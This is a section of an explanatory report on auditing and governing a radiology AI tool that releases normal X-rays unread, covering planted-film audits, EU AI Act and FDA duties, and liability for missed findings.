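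Thirty planted films a month would be enough for the X-ray hospital to test its radiology department as a whole. If the department must catch at least 24 to pass, it will pass about 97% of the time if its radiologists catch 90% of such errors, and about 2% of the time if they catch only 60%. Testing individual radiologists would take much longer. With ten radiologists, each sees three planted films a month, so the hospital would need ten months to collect 30 results for each.

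Each planted film needs a fictitious patient, and the system has to intercept the signed report before it reaches a real record. The films should include faint findings as well as obvious ones, or the catch rate will look better than it is. Adding 30 findings to 4,000 drafts that already contain ten also quadruples the number of findings, which may make radiologists more alert. That is good for patients, but the hospital can't assume the same catch rate once the planting stops.

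The hospital can also hide the draft on a random 5% of films and compare how often radiologists find planted abnormalities with and without it. If they find 90% without a draft and 50% with one, the drafts are the problem. The heart-sound experiment suggests that showing drafts only after the radiologist has answered may not solve it. If radiologists find few abnormalities either way, the lists are probably too long or the films too hard.

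## Legal requirements and responsibility for deferral

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor US device law sets an error rate at which a hospital must stop software from releasing cases. From August 2028, the AI Act will require hospitals to monitor the X-ray tool and suspend it if it becomes dangerous. US federal law puts most duties on the manufacturer.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The X-ray tool falls under two European laws. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 treats software that informs diagnosis as a medical device, and an independent body normally has to assess it before sale. The AI Act of 2024 classes AI medical devices that need this assessment as high-risk.

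Article 14 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, in proportion to its risks and autonomy. Overseers must be able to notice malfunctions, override an output and stop the system in a safe state. The Article requires two people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. It does not require a clinician to read every film, so audits, alarms and a stop switch could arguably satisfy it.

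Article 26 sets out the duties of the *deployer*, here the hospital.

| Duty in Article 26 | What it could mean for the X-ray hospital |
|---|---|
| Follow the manufacturer's instructions | Release only the kinds of film that the instructions allow |
| Give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | The radiologist on duty can switch release off without asking a manager |
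| Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions | Audit released films and keep the chart up to date |
| Suspend use, and inform the manufacturer and the authorities, if there is reason to think the system presents a risk | Stop the tool when the chart reaches its upper level |
| Report serious incidents immediately | Report a death that followed a missed collapsed lung |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Keep them longer, because some missed findings surface years later |

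A product "presents a risk" in this sense if it could do more harm than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. Ten missed findings a month might be acceptable in a tool with a known sensitivity of 99%, but 40 would be hard to defend. Once the hospital has reason to suspect such a risk, the restricted state in the three-state rule is probably not enough, because the Article calls for suspension. The Act doesn't specify whether running the tool in shadow mode counts as use. If it does, the hospital could not run a suspended tool on live films to collect evidence for its return test.

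The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties by a year, to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a type and model, so a private hospital could install its first copy of an older tool in 2029 without having to meet any of these duties. A tool can perform worse after the hospital replaces its detectors, even if the tool's design is unchanged.

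The Omnibus also requires the European Commission to identify, by August 2027, where device law already protects patients equally well. The Commission may then limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14 but not Article 26. Manufacturers could therefore face fewer design rules under the Act, while hospitals would keep all their duties. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to a list of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly, so Article 26 would no longer cover the X-ray tool.

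### European law that already applies

The Medical Device Regulation already obliges manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. It leaves most of hospitals' duties to national law, but anyone who changes a device's intended purpose takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A hospital that bought software to assist radiologists and then let it issue reports alone could take on these obligations.

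A 2013 directive on radiation protection may be a bigger obstacle. It requires every medical X-ray to take place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, which includes evaluating the result. A radiologist might argue that approving and supervising a deferral rule meets this requirement, but a regulator might insist that a person look at each image. Which interpretation applies depends partly on how each country has written the directive into its own law.

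Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person, with stricter conditions for health data. A "normal" report may be such a decision if it ends an investigation, but may not be if a family doctor weighs it together with the patient's symptoms.

### When decision support is a device in the United States

In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support from device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the exemption. Software has to meet four criteria:

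- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and similar equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the first criterion, which the X-ray tool fails, so the tool is a device even if it only advises. Release would also fail the other criteria that depend on a clinician. For example, software that settled cases from blood results alone would make no recommendation to a professional, and nobody would review its reasons.

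The fourth criterion explains why Congress exempted advisory software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes its requirement that the professional not be intended to "rely primarily" on the recommendation. A doctor can reject a bad warning about a drug interaction if the program shows the evidence, but a bare risk score gives the doctor much less to check.

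However, the criterion concerns only what the software enables clinicians to do, so a program that displays its reasons clearly may qualify even at a hospital where doctors sign its drafts in four seconds. Advisory software outside FDA review can also perform poorly. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which had no FDA clearance and was subject only to hospitals' own governance, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026).

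The guidance is the FDA's reading of the statute and does not bind courts. Covington reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chair of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions that Congress had not written. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA issued the revision without seeking public comment and that the revision never specifically mentions AI.

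### What FDA authorization covers

The FDA authorizes a device for a stated use. It can allow software to act without a clinician's interpretation, as it did in 2018 with IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease. But clearance to mark suspicious films for a radiologist does not cover releasing the other films without a radiologist's review. Doctors may use a device for other purposes when treating their own patients, but that permission is hard to apply when no doctor considers the individual film. State licensing law is another obstacle. Utah removed it for its renewal pilot by agreeing not to enforce some of the state's rules.

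Clearance is also weak evidence that patients benefit. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices cleared by December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. Radiology accounted for 78% of the devices.

The hospital has a federal reporting duty of its own. If it learns that a device may have contributed to a death, it must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules do not require the hospital to look for errors, so one that never audits released films may have little to report.

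A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer change an authorized device without a new application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan in advance. For the X-ray tool, a plan could allow the manufacturer to retrain the model on films from new detectors if the new version reached a specified sensitivity on a specified test.

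The plan could not turn a tool that marks films into one that releases them, because the changes must stay within the intended use. The hospital also could not rely on the plan to decide whether to restore release after a suspension, because the FDA's approval covers changes to a product, whereas the return test measures how that product performs with one hospital's patients and equipment. An authorized update may itself create a problem, since the hospital can suspend release beforehand only if it knows the update is coming. Censinet, which sells risk-management software, recommends that contracts require vendors to give notice of material changes.

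### The Joint Commission recommendations

The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, many of which rely on its accreditation to receive public insurance payments. In September 2025, it issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals keep testing AI tools for accuracy, errors, harm and bias, monitor them more often where the risk to patients is higher, and tell patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care.

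The recommendations were voluntary when they appeared. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen said that the Joint Commission had not yet made them part of accreditation, though it might be moving in that direction. He considered the recommendations good but probably unworkable for many hospitals if taken seriously. People at large health systems had told him that vetting one complex algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000.

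This expense could take up most of a year's savings at the X-ray hospital. The tool saves 4,000 readings a month and the audit uses 200, for a net saving of 45,600 readings a year, or $456,000 if a reading costs $10. A hospital one-tenth the size would need about seven to eleven years to recover the same expense, before paying for any monitoring. Cohen would prefer hospitals to share evaluations, which would help with the initial vetting but would not replace local audits.

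### Who answers for an error

Several kinds of responsibility overlap when software harms a patient. The systematic review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* distinguishes legal liability, the treating clinician's duties, the hospital's duty to govern the software, and the vendor's obligations. It finds all four poorly specified. The table applies general principles of negligence and product liability to the X-ray hospital. The result in a real case would depend on the country or state.

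| What happened | Who would probably answer | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The tool released a film with a finding | The manufacturer for a defect; the hospital for how it chose, set up and monitored the tool | Whether to judge the tool against a radiologist or against its expected error rate |
| A clinician misread a deferred film | The clinician, and often the hospital as employer | How far a misleading draft excuses the clinician |
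| Nobody read a deferred film in time | The hospital | How much delay is reasonable during a suspension |
| The hospital suspended the tool too late | The hospital, and the manufacturer if it knew of the fault and gave no warning | How much auditing is reasonable |

A released case is the hardest to fit into existing law. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* points out that negligence law usually assumes an identifiable human whose conduct a court can examine. No radiologist read the released film, so an injured patient could instead argue that the hospital was negligent to let software decide. In the running example, clinicians would have caught nine of the ten findings that the tool releases each month, so the patient could probably show that a human reading would have helped. The hospital could answer that the tool's benefits outweigh those misses,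 but the readings it saved went to other patients.

The patient may also have a claim against the manufacturer. A 2024 European directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a manufacturer can remain liable for defects that its later updates introduce. But a tool that misses 1% of findings is not necessarily defective if its instructions state that rate. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. Many also let a manufacturer meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, which makes little sense if no doctor sees the case.

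The law is more familiar for a deferred case because a clinician makes the decision. Following the software does not necessarily count against that clinician. *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarizes experiments in which mock jurors did not judge doctors more harshly for accepting AI advice that matched standard care. However, the clinician can't be held responsible for a film that never arrived. If the tool defers a film on Friday evening and nobody opens it until Monday, the fault lies in the handover.

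Liability for a late suspension depends on what the hospital knew and what it should have known. If managers leave the tool running for three weeks after an alarm, it releases about 28 more findings, and the hospital's chart shows when they had reason to stop it. A written rule can therefore be evidence against a hospital that ignores it. Following the rule can show that the hospital took the risk seriously, but a court might still find the audit too small. With a 5% audit and a single alarm level of 4, about 112 findings go out before the alarm, and no statute or published standard settles whether that is reasonable.

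### What hospitals do and whom people blame

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. The review does not establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes once software goes live, because a hospital may have an oversight committee that its researchers did not mention.

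The limits of existing guidance may be part of the reason. Many frameworks and reporting guidelines exist for decision-support software, but Evans (2026) notes limitations in how they cover health professionals' involvement. AHRQ does give frontline staff a role, recommending that hospitals define what counts as an AI safety event, give staff a way to report worrying outputs and compare real performance with the vendor's figures.

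Some hospitals already monitor their software. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* describes how a separate assurance team at Mount Sinai in New York tests higher-risk tools before deployment and monitors them in use. The work is hard to scale. Mount Sinai has more than 100 live uses of AI, and Inova Health in Virginia adds at least 12 AI features a month to the 70 it already runs.

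Patients may hold hospitals responsible whatever the courts decide. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), participants attributed more responsibility to the hospital when an adverse event involved AI than when it involved a physician alone, and said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action. These reactions were weaker if the physician had worked interactively with the AI. Participants reported what they thought they would do, which may not predict how many injured patients sue.

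In other surveys, respondents blame clinicians more. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey in which respondents could name several parties, found that 77.4% held the clinician responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the institution. The two results are compatible because the dental survey measured whom respondents hold responsible when a clinician uses AI, while Choi and colleagues measured how AI changes the blame that falls on a hospital.

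Blame of this kind could lead hospitals to choose the wrong safeguard. A hospital that fears complaints may prefer to have a radiologist sign every draft, because a doctor's involvement softens the public's reaction and lets the hospital share responsibility. But the signature may protect the hospital more than its patients if the radiologist catches only half of the errors.
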